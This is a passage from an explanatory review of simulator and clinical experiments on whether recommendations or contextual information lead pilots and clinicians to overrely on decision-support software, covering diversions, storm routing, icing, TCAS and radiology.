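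The pilots disagreed about what the software should assess. One wanted it to consider only facts such as wind and fuel, and leave the airline's preferences and familiarity with an airport to the crew. Another wanted it to judge when a situation is so serious that landing outside the normal limits is acceptable. That is one of the hardest judgements a captain makes, and some pilots will not want software to make it.

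### Process-oriented support

From these results, Zhang and colleagues developed a more general proposal called process-oriented support. They argue that designers should find out what people struggle with on the way to a decision and help with that, rather than start by asking how software could make the decision. They consider both continuous support and Miller's evaluative AI special cases of this approach.

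Under the proposal, users should also be able to see what each figure means and adjust the program to their goals, for example by editing criteria, hiding airports or pinning one to the top of the table. Recommendations are optional and should come late enough to confirm or challenge an idea the user already has.

Most of this is sensible advice for designers regardless of what happened at Hanover, because it follows from the interviews, where almost everyone agreed on what was useful. The claim that it reduces overreliance depends on the experiment and is much less certain. The timing of recommendations is also untested. The combined design showed its ranking as soon as pilots entered the emergency, in the hope that they had already formed an opinion from a few minutes with the table.

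### Limits of the simulator

The pilots in this study worked alone, although airline pilots normally work in pairs. Recruiting individual pilots was already difficult, and the researchers were also interested in a future with one pilot in the cockpit. A second pilot might have asked about the traffic, which would probably have lowered the error rate in every group. It is unclear whether this would have narrowed the gap between the groups.

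The "AI" was a scoring function that the researchers had tuned by hand, without machine learning. This makes little difference to the Hanover trap, since a trained model without traffic data would have the same gap. But a trained model might also rank a poor airport highly for reasons that nobody can find in the table, and the study doesn't show how pilots would cope with that.

Every group flew the same two scenarios before the Hamburg flight, so the fixed order of scenarios does not bias the comparison between groups on that flight. But the researchers measured reliance on a program that pilots had just seen give two acceptable recommendations. This is realistic, since a certified system would usually be right. The fixed order also means that comparisons between scenarios mix the effects of urgency and practice, because pilots knew the tablet better by the time Hamburg closed.

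Hanover was also one of the airline's preferences. Two pilots who tested the scenario beforehand had asked what the company wanted, so the researchers decided to answer "Hanover, Berlin or Düsseldorf" if anyone else asked. A participant who asked and then chose Hanover may have been following the airline. For pilots with recommendations, the program recommended Hanover but not Berlin, while the airline's answer included both. The recommendation and the airline's preference together may have been more persuasive than the recommendation alone.

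The experiment probably favored continuous support. Pilots used it for a couple of minutes at a time, in a study about diversions, knowing that something was about to go wrong. On an ordinary flight, the chance of diverting is a fraction of a percent. A pilot who has seen the same table on several hundred uneventful flights may stop reading it, just as participants in Parasuraman's experiments stopped watching their gauges. Continuous support depends on pilots paying attention when nothing is happening, and the experiment could not test whether they would.

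Finally, overlooking the traffic might have done little harm on a real flight. The crew had about an hour, and a controller would presumably have told them about the queue at Hanover once they asked to go there. They could then have chosen Berlin, though with less fuel left. The experiment stopped when the pilot announced an airport, so it recorded what pilots had overlooked by then, but not whether they would have found out later.

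### Work since 2024

Nobody appears to have repeated the experiment. The publication list on Zhang's university page includes work from October 2026 but no study with pilots after this one. The closest recent work at DLR, *Designing for Appropriate Trust in AI-Based Pilot Assistance* (Ternus, 2026), compared two levels of transparency in the IPAS adviser, so it did not test advice against information alone.

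Later papers state the result more firmly than the original study did. Zhang and Reicherts (2025), in *Augmenting Human Cognition With Generative AI*, write that continuous support led to less overreliance than recommendations, but they don't mention that the difference was six pilots against four. Reicherts, Zhang and colleagues (2025) describe it the same way in *AI, Help Me Think—but for Myself*. Readers of these papers would reasonably assume that the experiment had established the finding.

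That second paper reports a new experiment on a similar question, in which people used a language model to help them invest in a selection of funds. One version recommended funds. The other asked people to write down their own plan and reasons, then commented on what they had missed. With comments on their own plan, people diversified their investments slightly better and made fewer trades. But they found the recommendations more useful for new ideas, and were evenly split on which version they preferred. Zhang and Reicherts suggest that the best time to give someone advice is when they have a rough idea but are still weighing it up, because later advice has to compete with a decision they have already made.

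Pilots dealing with an engine fire can hardly stop to write out a plan, but evidence from emergency medicine suggests that they may not need to. In the experiment in *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025), a display collected and summarised patient information as it came in. Participants had often made an initial decision from this summary before the AI's recommendation appeared, and then used the recommendation to check their decision. Six pilots with the combined design did the same over the Atlantic, when the tablet recommended the airport they had already picked. It is less clear what they would have done if it had recommended a different one.

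## Other comparisons of advice and information, from helicopter routes to collision warnings

In other simulator studies, pilots flew helicopters around bad weather, rerouted airliners around thunderstorms or landed with ice on the wings or tail, and received advice that was worse than what they could work out for themselves. These studies test whether the Hanover result holds elsewhere. Because the tasks allow different amounts of time to think, they also help test the common view that pilots need advice when time is short and information when they have longer.

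### A gap between two storms

*Human-automation interaction for helicopter flight* (Friesen, Borst and colleagues, 2022) compared three navigation displays in a simulator at Delft University of Technology. Eight helicopter pilots flew to three targets in turn and hovered at each for ten seconds. They had to keep out of circular areas of bad weather, take the shortest safe route and predict whether their fuel would last. Five of the pilots had private licences and three had commercial or higher ones. The eight averaged 1,500 flying hours, though the least experienced had about 100.

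The baseline display was a map showing the helicopter, the targets and the weather. The advisory display added a recommended route. The constraint-based display, which followed the principles of ecological interface design, added the limits on possible routes and left the choice to the pilot.

Both aids relied on the same calculation. The program laid a grid of 201 by 101 points over the area between the helicopter and the target. For each point, it checked whether the helicopter could fly there, turn once and continue to the target without entering bad weather, and how much longer this would be than flying direct. The advisory display drew the shortest safe route. The constraint-based display highlighted every safe turning point and drew ellipses to show the extra distance. If the target is $d$ kilometres away, turning anywhere on the ellipse for $k$ extra kilometres makes the flight $d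 + k$ long. At its widest, that ellipse reaches

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\sqrt{(d+k)^2 - d^2}$$

to either side of the direct route. For a target 10 kilometres away, the first ellipse reaches about 2.3 kilometres to each side, so a pilot could see that quite a wide detour costs only one kilometre of fuel.

The program considered only routes with a single turn. Friesen and colleagues kept this limit simple so that pilots would quickly understand it. They then created two situations outside the program's limits. In one, the shortest route led through a gap between two areas of bad weather but needed two turns, so both aids led the pilot around the outside. In the other, a new area of bad weather appeared during the flight. Every display showed it on the map, but the program left it out of its calculations, so the recommended route ran straight through it and some of the highlighted turning points were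 no longer safe. The new weather also always reversed the best side to pass on, for example from left to right.

Each pilot faced both situations with each display, making 16 decisions per display. Friesen and colleagues report that pilots chose the best route in 6 of 16 decisions with the advisory display and in 14 of 16 with each of the others. The difference was largest for the gap, which all eight pilots found with the plain map and seven found with the constraint-based display, but only two found with the advisory display. When new weather appeared, four of the eight pilots using the advisory display still went around it on the side the program had suggested.

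These figures are slightly inconsistent. The published test results for the new weather are possible only if all eight pilots chose the best side with both other displays, which would make the totals 16 and 15 instead of 14 and 14. The contrast with the advisory display is clear either way. It was statistically significant for the gap but not for the new weather, where the p-value of 0.018 missed the stricter threshold of 0.01 that the researchers used because they ran several tests.

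This is firmer evidence against recommendations than the Hanover result. The same pilots used every display, so differences between people cannot explain the gap between six and 14, and geometry determined the best route, so no expert panel had to judge it. Both experiments suggest that a recommendation can make decisions worse, but neither found that extra contextual information improves them. The constraint-based display did no better than the plain map, and continuous support at Hanover did no better than the plain table.

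The constraint-based display may have done little harm partly because some pilots hardly used it. They found it hard to learn and said it took a lot of work, and some never set a turning point with it. Helicopter pilots usually need both hands to fly, so selecting ellipses on the display competes with controlling the aircraft.

The advice helped on flights without new weather. No pilot with the advisory display overestimated how much of the course the fuel would cover, whereas there were four overestimates with the plain map and five with the constraint-based display. When new weather appeared, however, three of the seven advisory-display pilots with usable predictions thought they had enough fuel for the next leg and then ran out. One pilot made this mistake with the constraint-based display and none did with the plain map, although these differences were not statistically significant. The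 three advisory-display pilots who ran out had all gone around on the longer side.

Pilots nevertheless preferred the advisory display overall, most clearly when new weather had made its advice obviously wrong. The researchers had expected pilots to prefer the constraint-based display in that situation, as they had in an earlier study by the same team, *Design and Evaluation of a Constraint-Based Head-Up Display for Helicopter Obstacle Avoidance* (Friesen and Masarati, 2021).

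Friesen and colleagues suggest that even a wrong route gave pilots a starting point, which they could adjust to avoid the new weather with less effort than planning again. Most pilots may also not have noticed that the advice had led them to a worse route, although a few remarked during the flight that they should have gone the other way. Pilots' ratings of their own situation awareness could not reveal this, because people cannot report a gap in the weather that they never saw.

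### Routes around thunderstorms

The workload of flying might explain why helicopter pilots accepted a ready-made route, but Layton, Smith and McCoy (1994) found in *Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning* that airline pilots working at a desk, not flying, were also drawn to a poor one. Their 30 pilots, from eight major airlines, each replanned four flights after bad weather had blocked the original route.

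All the pilots had the same maps, forecasts and wind data, but the program helped them in different ways. Ten pilots sketched their own routes one waypoint at a time, and the computer filled in fuel, arrival time and altitude. Another ten could also ask for the shortest route within limits they set on turbulence and rain. The last ten saw a route suggested by the computer as soon as the flight began, and could then use both of the other tools. The table shows how many of the ten pilots in each group chose each route.

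| Flight | Route chosen | Sketching only | Could ask for a route | Saw a suggestion at once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Portland to Northbrook | The computer's northern route, close to the storm | 2 | 9 | 9 |
| Oakland to Joliet | A southern route, against the wind | 4 | 1 at most | 0 |
| Cheyenne to San Antonio | The computer's poor eastern route | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Albuquerque to New Orleans | A northern route, shorter but in the storm's path | 5 | 5 | 7 |

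The flight to San Antonio was designed so that the program would recommend a poor route. The program treated weather forecasts as certain, so it suggested an eastern route through the narrow gap between two severe thunderstorms. Such storms can grow quickly in summer, and these two might have merged. A western route was safer, though it involved some turbulence.

*An Empirical Evaluation of Graphical Interfaces to Support Flight Planning*, by Smith, McCoy and colleagues, reports in its abstract that one design caused four times as many pilots to accept a poor route. The numbers behind that ratio are four pilots and one. By Fisher's test, chance would produce a gap at least this wide in the same direction about 15% of the time. The ratio is weak evidence, but what the pilots did and said while thinking aloud is more informative.

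Nine of the ten pilots who saw the suggestion at once worked out routes on both sides of the storms in detail, compared with five of those who only sketched. Several then noticed moderate turbulence on the last third of the western route, rejected it and went back to the computer's eastern route. They did not examine that route as critically or consider that the forecast might be wrong. One of them said afterwards that the western route was better. Layton and colleagues think "overreliance" is too shallow an explanation, because these pilots had searched for alternatives and went back to the computer's route when they found a fault in their own.

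The flight from Portland suggests why sketching can help. To draw a route north of the storm, pilots had to zoom in and choose the next waypoint, and at one waypoint they could see how close the shorter path came to the storm. Six of the ten went further north in case the forecast was wrong. Those who received a complete route mostly looked at it on the national map, where it seemed fine. The route was acceptable, so their lighter checking did no harm on that flight.

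Sketching did not guarantee a good route, however. On the flight from Oakland, three of the pilots who only sketched did not check the winds, and four of the sketch-only pilots chose southern routes that took about eight minutes longer and used 3% more fuel. On the San Antonio flight, one pilot went all the way around the eastern side of the storms, which used 24% more fuel than the western route. Another chose the dangerous eastern route without any suggestion, picking each waypoint without looking at the whole journey. Across the four flights, the suggestions improved some decisions and worsened others, but the mistakes were not equally serious, because being caught between two thunderstorms is much worse than losing eight minutes.

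The researchers repeated the experiment with 27 airline dispatchers, the ground staff who plan flights. From the results for both groups, Smith, McCoy and Layton (1997), in *Brittleness in the design of cooperative problem-solving systems*, concluded that an early suggestion can influence how people assess the situation as well as which solution they prefer. This fits the proposal to withhold a recommendation until the pilot has a plan. Layton and colleagues instead suggested showing the best route on each side of a storm, so that users would have to look at the weather to choose between them. They did not test this, and they warned that users might overlook a better route than the two shown.

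### Ice on the wing or on the tail

Unlike the flight planners, a pilot dealing with ice may have very little time. The right response depends on whether the ice has stalled the wing or the tailplane, and confusing the two makes matters worse. If the wing stalls, the pilot should lower the nose. If the tailplane stalls, the nose drops by itself, and the pilot generally has to pull back and raise the flaps.

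Sarter and Schroeder (2001), in *Supporting decision making and action selection under time pressure and uncertainty*, compared two displays for in-flight icing. The status display told pilots where the ice was, and the command display told them what to do. Nine pilots used each display and another nine had neither. Each of the 27 flew 20 approaches in a moving simulator that reproduced the shaking caused by ice. Eight approaches had ice on the wing, eight had ice on the tail and four had no ice. The displays were right 70% of the time.

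Accurate information from either display helped pilots cope with the ice. Inaccurate information from either one left them worse off than pilots with no display, especially when the display gave commands. Pilots stalled in 30% of cases without an aid, 18% with accurate information and 89% with inaccurate information, according to *Smart Icing Systems for Aircraft Icing Safety* (Bragg, Basar and colleagues, 2002), which does not separate the two displays.

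These rates can be used to estimate how accurate the aid would need to be. If $b$ is the rate of bad outcomes without the aid, $g$ the rate when the aid is right and $w$ the rate when it is wrong, the aid breaks even when it is right in a share

$$r^* = \frac{w - b}{w - g}$$

of cases. Here this is $(89 - 30)/(89 - 18)$, or about 83%. At the 70% accuracy tested, the same rates imply stalls in about 39% of cases, so pilots would have been safer without the aid. The estimate is rough because pilots might follow a more accurate aid more readily, which would make its remaining errors more harmful and raise the break-even point.

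When contextual information is false and pilots cannot quickly check it, leaving the decision to them gives little protection. In the icing study, the status display sometimes gave the wrong location for the ice, and a pilot who relied on that location would have chosen the wrong response. The table at Hanover was incomplete, but the facts in it were correct.

Bragg and colleagues recommend commands when a pilot has to respond immediately to an urgent problem such as a stall, even though some commands will be wrong. They recommend a status display when there is more time or when a wrong action would have very severe consequences. These recommendations conflict for a stall on approach, the situation the team studied, because it is urgent and a wrong response can be fatal.

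### Collision warnings and the duty to obey

For collision avoidance, aviation has settled firmly on giving pilots commands. Airliners carry the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), which uses transponder signals from nearby aircraft to estimate how soon they will be closest. It first gives a traffic advisory, which highlights the other aircraft on a display and helps the crew look for it. If the danger continues, it gives a resolution advisory, such as a command to climb or descend, typically 15 to 35 seconds before the closest approach. The designers assumed that a pilot would begin to respond within about five seconds.

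International rules require crews to follow a resolution advisory even if a controller tells them to do something else, unless following the advisory would endanger the aeroplane. They also forbid crews to manoeuvre in response to a traffic advisory alone. The traffic display provides useful context, but it shows the other aircraft's direction imprecisely and does not show what its crew intends to do.

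Even a perfect picture would leave a problem that airport choice does not have in this form. Suppose two aircraft are approaching each other at the same height, and each crew independently climbs with probability $q$ and otherwise descends. They both move the same way with probability

$$q^2 + (1-q)^2,$$

which is never less than one half. Real crews can do better when one aircraft is clearly higher, but at equal heights they need some way to agree. The two TCAS units exchange signals and give opposite commands. This works only if both crews obey, because a crew that does the opposite of its command will follow the other aircraft up or down.

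That happened on the night of 1 July 2002 near Überlingen in southern Germany. A Bashkirian Airlines Tupolev carrying 69 people, many of them schoolchildren, was at the same height as a DHL Boeing 757 carrying two pilots. The controller in Zurich, working two stations alone, noticed the conflict late and told the Tupolev to descend. Seconds later, TCAS commanded the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend. The Boeing's crew obeyed. In the Tupolev, the copilot pointed out the climb command, but the captain replied that the controller was sending them down. The controller, unaware of either TCAS command, repeated the instruction to descend. The aircraft collided about half a minute after the TCAS commands, and all 71 people died.

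The lesson people often draw from Überlingen, that pilots should trust the machine, is right for TCAS. But the crew had received conflicting advice from a controller and from TCAS, and kept to the advice they had already begun to follow. Layton's pilots did something similar when they fell back on the first route they saw. The Überlingen crew also lacked a clear rule for resolving the conflict. German investigators found that the regulations and manuals on TCAS were incomplete and partly contradictory. International rules now state that a TCAS command takes priority over a controller's instruction.

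Crews do not always obey clear rules. In 2007, Kuchar and Drumm of MIT Lincoln Laboratory reported on how pilots responded to resolution advisories in the Boston area. Pilots responded as quickly and strongly as the designers had assumed in only about 13% of cases. In about 63%, they moved in the right direction but too slowly or too gently, and in about 24% they moved the opposite way. Some had probably seen the other aircraft and decided that the manoeuvre was unnecessary. They may often have been right, but a pilot can be looking at the wrong aircraft, and the other crew is relying on both crews to follow their commands.

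Those figures are about two decades old and come from one region, so they are a poor guide to compliance today. A later version of the software replaced the spoken command "Adjust vertical speed, adjust" with "Level off, level off". Some pilots had misunderstood the old command and responded by climbing or descending faster. Airbus has also introduced an autopilot mode that flies the manoeuvre while the crew supervises. Pilots are supposed to obey the command within seconds and without weighing alternatives, so it is reasonable to ask whether they need to carry it out themselves.

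### Time, system limits and the cost of a wrong command

TCAS gives commands because two crews cannot discuss their options in 20 seconds. But more time did not protect pilots from bad advice. Layton's pilots could study maps for as long as they needed within a three-hour session, yet four of the ten who saw a suggestion immediately still took the route between the storms. In the earlier helicopter study, where pilots made quicker decisions to avoid obstacles at low altitude, the displays made no significant difference to measured performance. Time pressure affects how much a pilot gains from receiving an answer. For airport choices, even that gain is uncertain, since pilots with recommendations were no faster than those with continuous support.

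System limits explain more about when advice does harm. TCAS deals with a narrow problem, and most of the data it needs are the distance, height and movement of a few aircraft. It cannot detect an aircraft without a working transponder, and a climb can be dangerous for an aeroplane that is close to stalling. Designers know about these exceptions in advance, and crews learn that stall and ground warnings take priority, but nobody can write a comparable list of exceptions for diversions.

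Unlike TCAS, which prevents two crews from making the same choice, identical airport recommenders could cause crews to do so. If every aeroplane bound for Hamburg carried the same program and none of them exchanged information, the program would recommend Hanover to many of them, and the queue there would grow as more crews complied.

Pilots also need to be able to see when the advice has gone beyond its limits. In the Delft experiment, nobody followed the recommended route into the new weather, because the map showed that the route was unsafe. When the advice was safe but inferior, six of eight missed the better route. The Hanover recommendation also looked perfectly acceptable. Pilots seem fairly good at rejecting advice that breaks a visible rule, but much worse at noticing that a better option is available.

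The required accuracy differs so much between tasks because wrong commands do more harm in some than in others. An unnecessary TCAS climb usually changes the aircraft's height by a few hundred feet and gives the controller some extra work, while failing to climb when necessary may lead to a collision. Such a system can be worth obeying even if many of its commands prove unnecessary. The icing aid had to be right about 83% of the time because its errors led pilots to stall.

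Airport recommenders may face an even higher threshold because pilots usually choose well without them. In an invented example, unaided crews choose a bad airport in 5% of diversions, good advice lowers this to 2%, and bad advice raises it to 60%. The recommender would then have to be right in more than $(60 - 5)/(60 - 2)$, or about 95%, of diversions to prevent more bad choices than it caused. If unaided crews chose badly 20% of the time, the threshold would fall to about 69%. Evidence that crews often choose poor airports on their own would therefore strengthen the case for recommendations.

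## Whether adding reasons or context to a recommendation prevents overreliance

People who favour recommendations can argue that pilots in the Hanover and icing results had too little help judging the advice. If the software also showed why it chose an airport, how sure it was and what conditions were like there, pilots could accept good advice and reject bad advice. But reasons can also persuade, so a pilot who reads that Hanover has a long runway and light wind may become more confident in it without learning anything about the queue.

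### NASA's planner with and without reasons

NASA later built its Emergency Landing Planner into the Autonomous Constrained Flight Planner, a tool for ground operators. *Effects of Transparency on Pilot Trust and Agreement*, by Sadler, Battiste and colleagues, describes a 2016 experiment in which 12 airline pilots used the tool to find new airports for six aircraft at a time. Eleven of the pilots had more than 10,000 flying hours. Each pilot made 36 diversions across six scenarios, under time pressure.

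The simplest version of the planner recommended an airport and runway and gave the runway's length, the type of approach and the distance. Another version added the chance of landing at the first attempt, for example 55%. The fullest version also explained this figure in sentences about the route, approach and landing. In every version, pilots could open menus to read the weather broadcasts and approach charts.

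The best airport offered at least an 80% chance of landing at the first attempt for half the aircraft, but only 40% to 65% for the other half. The planner always recommended the airport it calculated to be best.

| What pilots did | Recommendation only | With the chance of success, with or without reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Checked the weather or charts, low-risk aircraft | About 62% | 28–34% |
| Checked the weather or charts, high-risk aircraft | 65% | 41–44% |
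| Looked into other airports, low-risk aircraft | 74% | 37–38% |
| Looked into other airports, high-risk aircraft | 73% | 76–78% |

Pilots trusted the planner more when it gave more information, and most when it gave reasons. They also checked its data less and, for low-risk aircraft, looked at other airports less. Both drops were statistically significant. The written reasons made little difference to either behaviour once pilots had the percentage.

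According to the paper's abstract, pilots also agreed with the planner more often when it was more transparent, but the increase was not statistically significant, as noted in the results section. Pilots followed the recommendation for most aircraft in every version, so there was little room for an increase.

### Is less checking a gain?

These pilots had six aircraft to land and little time, and the percentage seems to have helped them use their attention sensibly. Without it, they checked the high-risk and low-risk aircraft about equally often, so they apparently could not tell which ones needed more attention. When they had it, they kept looking for alternatives if the risk was high and saved time if it was low.

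The extra searching achieved little, however, because by the planner's calculation no better airport was available. When the risk was high and the planner gave full reasons, only two of the 12 pilots followed every recommendation, compared with five when it gave no percentage. If the planner was right, some pilots showed underreliance by rejecting the best available airport because its odds looked bad. The added information may have contributed to this.

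The lower rate of checking is also a concern because the percentage came from the same program as the recommendation. A program with no data on traffic would leave it out of both. It could recommend Hanover and correctly calculate a 95% chance of landing there on the first attempt, given the wind, runway and visibility. A pilot who misread this as a 95% chance that Hanover is a good choice would have a reason to stop checking.

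The checks that pilots skipped might not have revealed such a gap anyway. They mostly involved reading the weather and charts that the planner had already used, which can reveal an outdated report but not a factor the planner left out. Looking into other airports seems more likely to bring such a factor to mind, and pilots did this half as often for low-risk aircraft.

Sadler and colleagues never gave pilots a bad recommendation, so their experiment cannot show whether the added trust was deserved. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) review 22 experiments that measured whether people accept correct advice and reject incorrect advice. They conclude that how much people say they trust a system does not show whether they can do this.

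### Showing how sure the system is

*Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids* (McGuirl and Sarter, 2006) reports the best result for this approach among pilots. The study examined in-flight icing, where wrong advice had been very harmful in Sarter's earlier experiment. Thirty instructor pilots each flew 28 approaches in a moving simulator with an aid that used a neural network to detect ice and advise on the response. Half knew only the aid's overall reliability, while the other half saw a continually updated display of its confidence.

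Pilots who saw the aid's updated confidence had significantly fewer stalls. They were also more likely to reverse their first response when it was not working, and they estimated the aid's accuracy more precisely.

The stall rates from the earlier icing experiment (30% without an aid, 18% with correct information and 89% with incorrect information) show why this can work. Suppose, with invented figures, that the aid is right 95% of the time when its confidence is high and 45% when its confidence is low, and that each happens in half of cases, so that it is still right 70% of the time overall. If pilots follow it only when its confidence is high, they stall in

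$$\tfrac{1}{2}(0.95 \times 18 + 0.05 \times 89) + \tfrac{1}{2}(30) \approx 26\%$$

of cases. This is better than the 39% they would get by always following it, and better than flying without it. The aid is no more accurate than before, but pilots know when to ignore it.

This depends on the aid being less confident when it is wrong. That is plausible when a sensor reading could mean ice on either the wing or the tail, but less plausible when the software lacks a relevant fact, because the missing fact does not lower the confidence it calculates. The pilots in the icing experiment could also feel within seconds whether the aeroplane was recovering, which must have helped them reverse a bad response. A pilot who turns towards the wrong airport may notice nothing unusual for half an hour.

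Results outside aviation are less encouraging. Raees and Papangelis list uncertainty displays among the measures that did not affect whether people relied on AI appropriately. *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Based Decision Support Systems* describes the research as mixed and cites a study in which confidence percentages had little influence on people who also knew the system's overall accuracy. Most of the experiments in Raees and Papangelis's review tested members of the public, who had less at stake than a pilot trying to avoid a stall, even in a simulator.

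DLR tested a different kind of explanation in a master's thesis by Ternus (2024), *User-Centered Design of an Intelligent Pilot Advisory System for Non-Emergency Scenarios*. Ternus extended IPAS to normal flights, where it monitors the route and destination and suggests what to do if conditions change. Eighteen pilots used it in an A320 simulator, some with more detailed explanations than others.

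The two groups did not differ significantly in how trustworthy they found the system, except that in the second session, pilots given more detail were more satisfied that they had enough information to judge how far to trust it. But with about nine pilots in each group, the study was likely to detect a difference only if it was very large, around 1.4 standard deviations. The study also examined usability and trust, so it does not show whether the extra detail would help a pilot catch a mistake.

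Ternus argues that using the system on ordinary flights would help pilots learn how good it is before they need it. That is reasonable if they sometimes see it fail, but a long run of successes could make them complacent.

### Facts or explanations

Software can explain its recommendation or show the conditions that the recommendation depends on. *Aligning Judgment Using Task Context and Explanations to Improve Human-Recommender System Performance* (Srivastava and Feigh, 2024) compared these approaches using data from 180 members of the public. Participants commanded an imaginary spacecraft in orbit around Mars and had to decide whether to land a probe or abort. They studied six charts of the planned descent and made a decision, then saw the AI's recommendation and decided again. The AI was right 60% of the time and failed in particular weather conditions.

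One group of participants saw extra screens about the weather, navigation and entry angle before the charts, another got a one-sentence explanation with the recommendation, a third got both, and a fourth got neither. The group that got neither was right about 70% of the time, and the other groups were right about 80% of the time. Even with the extra information, people agreed with around 40% of the AI's wrong recommendations.

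Srivastava and Feigh conclude that context reduces overreliance more than explanations do, because people who had only an explanation changed their minds to match the AI slightly more often. The evidence is weaker than it appears. The paper gives a p-value far below 0.0001, but the test statistic it reports corresponds to about 0.02. The test also shows only that there was some difference among the four groups, not that context worked better than explanations. The groups with no help and with context alone also came from earlier experiments.

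The explanations were at an obvious disadvantage because, when the AI was wrong, they justified the wrong answer by citing charts that were ambiguous or even contradicted it. The context screens stayed accurate, and people who saw them also learned the AI's assessment of whether conditions were risky, which was always correct. Since the AI failed in certain weather, these people had the information they needed to predict its failures.

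A cockpit display could provide similar clues if designers know when the software tends to fail. For example, a tablet might warn that its weather reports are an hour old. At Hanover, the clue was not on the screen, and three of the eight pilots who had both context and recommendations overlooked the traffic.

People also took longer when they were given context, especially if they had to rate each chart, and they found the task more mentally demanding. The Mars task had no time limit, so the experiment does not show what happens when someone doesn't have the extra time.

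### Injured children and a late recommendation

Two medical experiments also combined recommendations with information, and their results seem to conflict. In the emergency medicine experiment in *To Recommend or Not to Recommend*, 35 doctors and other clinicians from six American health systems watched 12 short simulations based on real cases of injured children and decided whether each child needed a blood transfusion or brain surgery. They had about two minutes on average, including the time spent hearing the case described.

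In some cases, participants had no aid. In others, a display collected the child's vital signs and injuries as a voice reported them, and marked abnormal values. In the remaining cases, the same display also gave a recommendation for each treatment after the voice had finished. Three-quarters of the recommendations were correct.

Digital Watch's *AI shows promise in supporting emergency medical decisions* reports accuracy of 64.4% with information and recommendations, 56.3% with information alone and 55.8% with no aid. The improvement from information and recommendations was statistically significant compared with no aid but not compared with information alone (p = 0.15), so the experiment does not establish that adding recommendations to information helps. Decision times were about the same in all three conditions.

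Most of the improvement with the combined display was also present before participants saw the recommendation. They had settled about 80% of their final answers by then, and 64% of those early answers were right, compared with 55% for the information display, although the two displays were identical up to that point. A few participants corrected wrong answers after seeing a recommendation, which raised the accuracy of the remaining early answers, but there were too few of them to explain the gap. Perhaps participants concentrated harder when they expected a recommendation, or had easier cases, or the difference was partly chance.

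Seeing the recommendation made surprisingly little difference. Two measures that Raees and Papangelis describe separate good reliance from bad. One is how often people who start with a wrong answer switch when the AI is right. The other is how often people who start with a right answer keep it when the AI is wrong. The published counts allow a rough calculation of both:

$$\frac{15}{15 + 51} \approx 23\%, \qquad \frac{29}{29 + 2} \approx 94\%.$$

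The clinicians therefore resisted nearly all the bad advice that contradicted them, but they also rejected most of the good advice. Their own answers were not much better than guesses, because the researchers had chosen cases that were hard to judge. They would have been right 75% of the time if they had followed every recommendation, so overreliance was not their main problem.

Most pilots flying to Hamburg with the plain table avoided the trap, so a recommendation had less room to improve their decisions and more room to worsen them. In the trauma experiment, by contrast, even an unreliable aid performed better than the person using it.

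Some clinicians still valued disagreement with the AI. One emergency physician said it "made me step back and consider why the AI was recommending something". But 12 participants ignored the recommendations, and several thought them too crude for such decisions.

Participants worried less about the summarised information, which one of them called "pretty objective". The researchers consider this a risk, since a summary can also mislead by emphasising the wrong facts. They suggest showing which information is missing. A diversion tablet could, for example, display "traffic: no data" beside Hanover. This would have exposed the planted gap, but only if a designer had thought to include traffic.

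### X-rays and the patient's history

In radiology, an AI's advice seems to have distracted doctors from information that only they had. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023) had 227 radiologists assess chest X-rays in four conditions: with the image alone, with an AI's estimate of the chance of each disease, with the patient's clinical history, or with both. The history included the reason for the X-ray, vital signs and laboratory results, none of which the AI used. *OmniMechanism Design for Human-AI Collaboration with Impressionable Minds* (2026), which reuses the data, reports 324 X-rays. In one part of the experiment, each radiologist read 15 of them in each condition.

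Seeing the patient's history made radiologists more accurate. Seeing the AI's estimates did not, on average, even though the AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. The estimates improved accuracy when the AI was very confident or the radiologist was unsure, and reduced it when the AI was unsure or the radiologist was confident.

Agarwal and colleagues attribute this to two errors. Radiologists gave the AI too little weight, and they treated its estimate as independent of their own reading. If two pieces of evidence really are independent, the odds of a disease are

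$$\text{odds after} = \text{odds before} \times R_{\text{own}} \times R_{\text{AI}},$$

where each $R$ is how many times more likely that evidence is if the patient has the disease. Suppose the odds start at one to one, and both the radiologist and the AI notice the same shadow, which is four times as common in patients with the disease. Multiplying both in gives odds of 16 to 1, or a 94% chance. But there is only one shadow. If neither has noticed anything else, the odds should be 4 to 1, or 80%.

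Pilots can easily make the same mistake. If a captain gets a recommendation for Hanover and then confirms the wind in the table next to it, the check isn't independent, because the program used the same wind report. Calling the tower would be a better check.

*Does AI Crowd Out Context?*, a working paper from the business school INSEAD, examines how radiologists used the clinical history in an experiment of this kind. Without the AI, the history helped them most in the cases where it was most valuable. When they also saw the AI's estimate, this pattern reversed, and they moved further from a fully informed judgement in those cases.

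Radiologists can reasonably rely less on a patient's history when AI helps them read the image. If the image and the history are equally precise, each should get half the weight. If the AI then doubles the precision of what the image reveals, the history should get only a third. But the value that radiologists drew from the history fell by about 2.6 times as much as this reasoning justifies. They stayed active, but paid less attention to the history and kept closer to the AI's estimate. The effect appeared in all but the most skilled groups.

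If radiologists concentrated on the image and gave too much weight to their own reading of it, they could have given the AI too little weight and still used the patient's history less when they had the AI. Neither paper shows that this happened.

Of the two medical experiments, the radiology one is closer to the Hanover problem. The software could not take the patient's history into account, just as it could not take the traffic into account in the Hanover problem. In the trauma experiment, the display summarised the same facts that the recommendation relied on, so there was no outside information that the recommendation could lead participants to neglect. The radiologists also saw the AI's estimate while they assessed the image, whereas the trauma recommendations came last.

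### Deciding before seeing the advice

If early advice distracts people from what they know, designers can delay it. One way is cognitive forcing, in which the software makes people think before they get an answer, for instance by requiring a provisional decision. In Raees and Papangelis's review, cognitive forcing is one of the few measures that had a positive effect on appropriate reliance, while explanations that list the important features or show similar examples had no positive effect.

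Choosing an airport from the plain table first might well have helped the pilots who received recommendations when the program recommended Hanover. Most of them would presumably have already made a sound choice, and if they were as stubborn as the trauma clinicians, they would have kept it.

But the same stubbornness makes good advice less useful. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* reviews experiments in which people who decided before seeing the advice accepted less of it, whether or not it was right. The clinicians in the trauma experiment usually decided first without being told to, and they gave about half of their initial answers before hearing the results of the physical examination. They changed only 11% of their answers. A crew already committed to Vienna, as on Flight 3378, might dismiss a recommendation for Zagreb in the same way.

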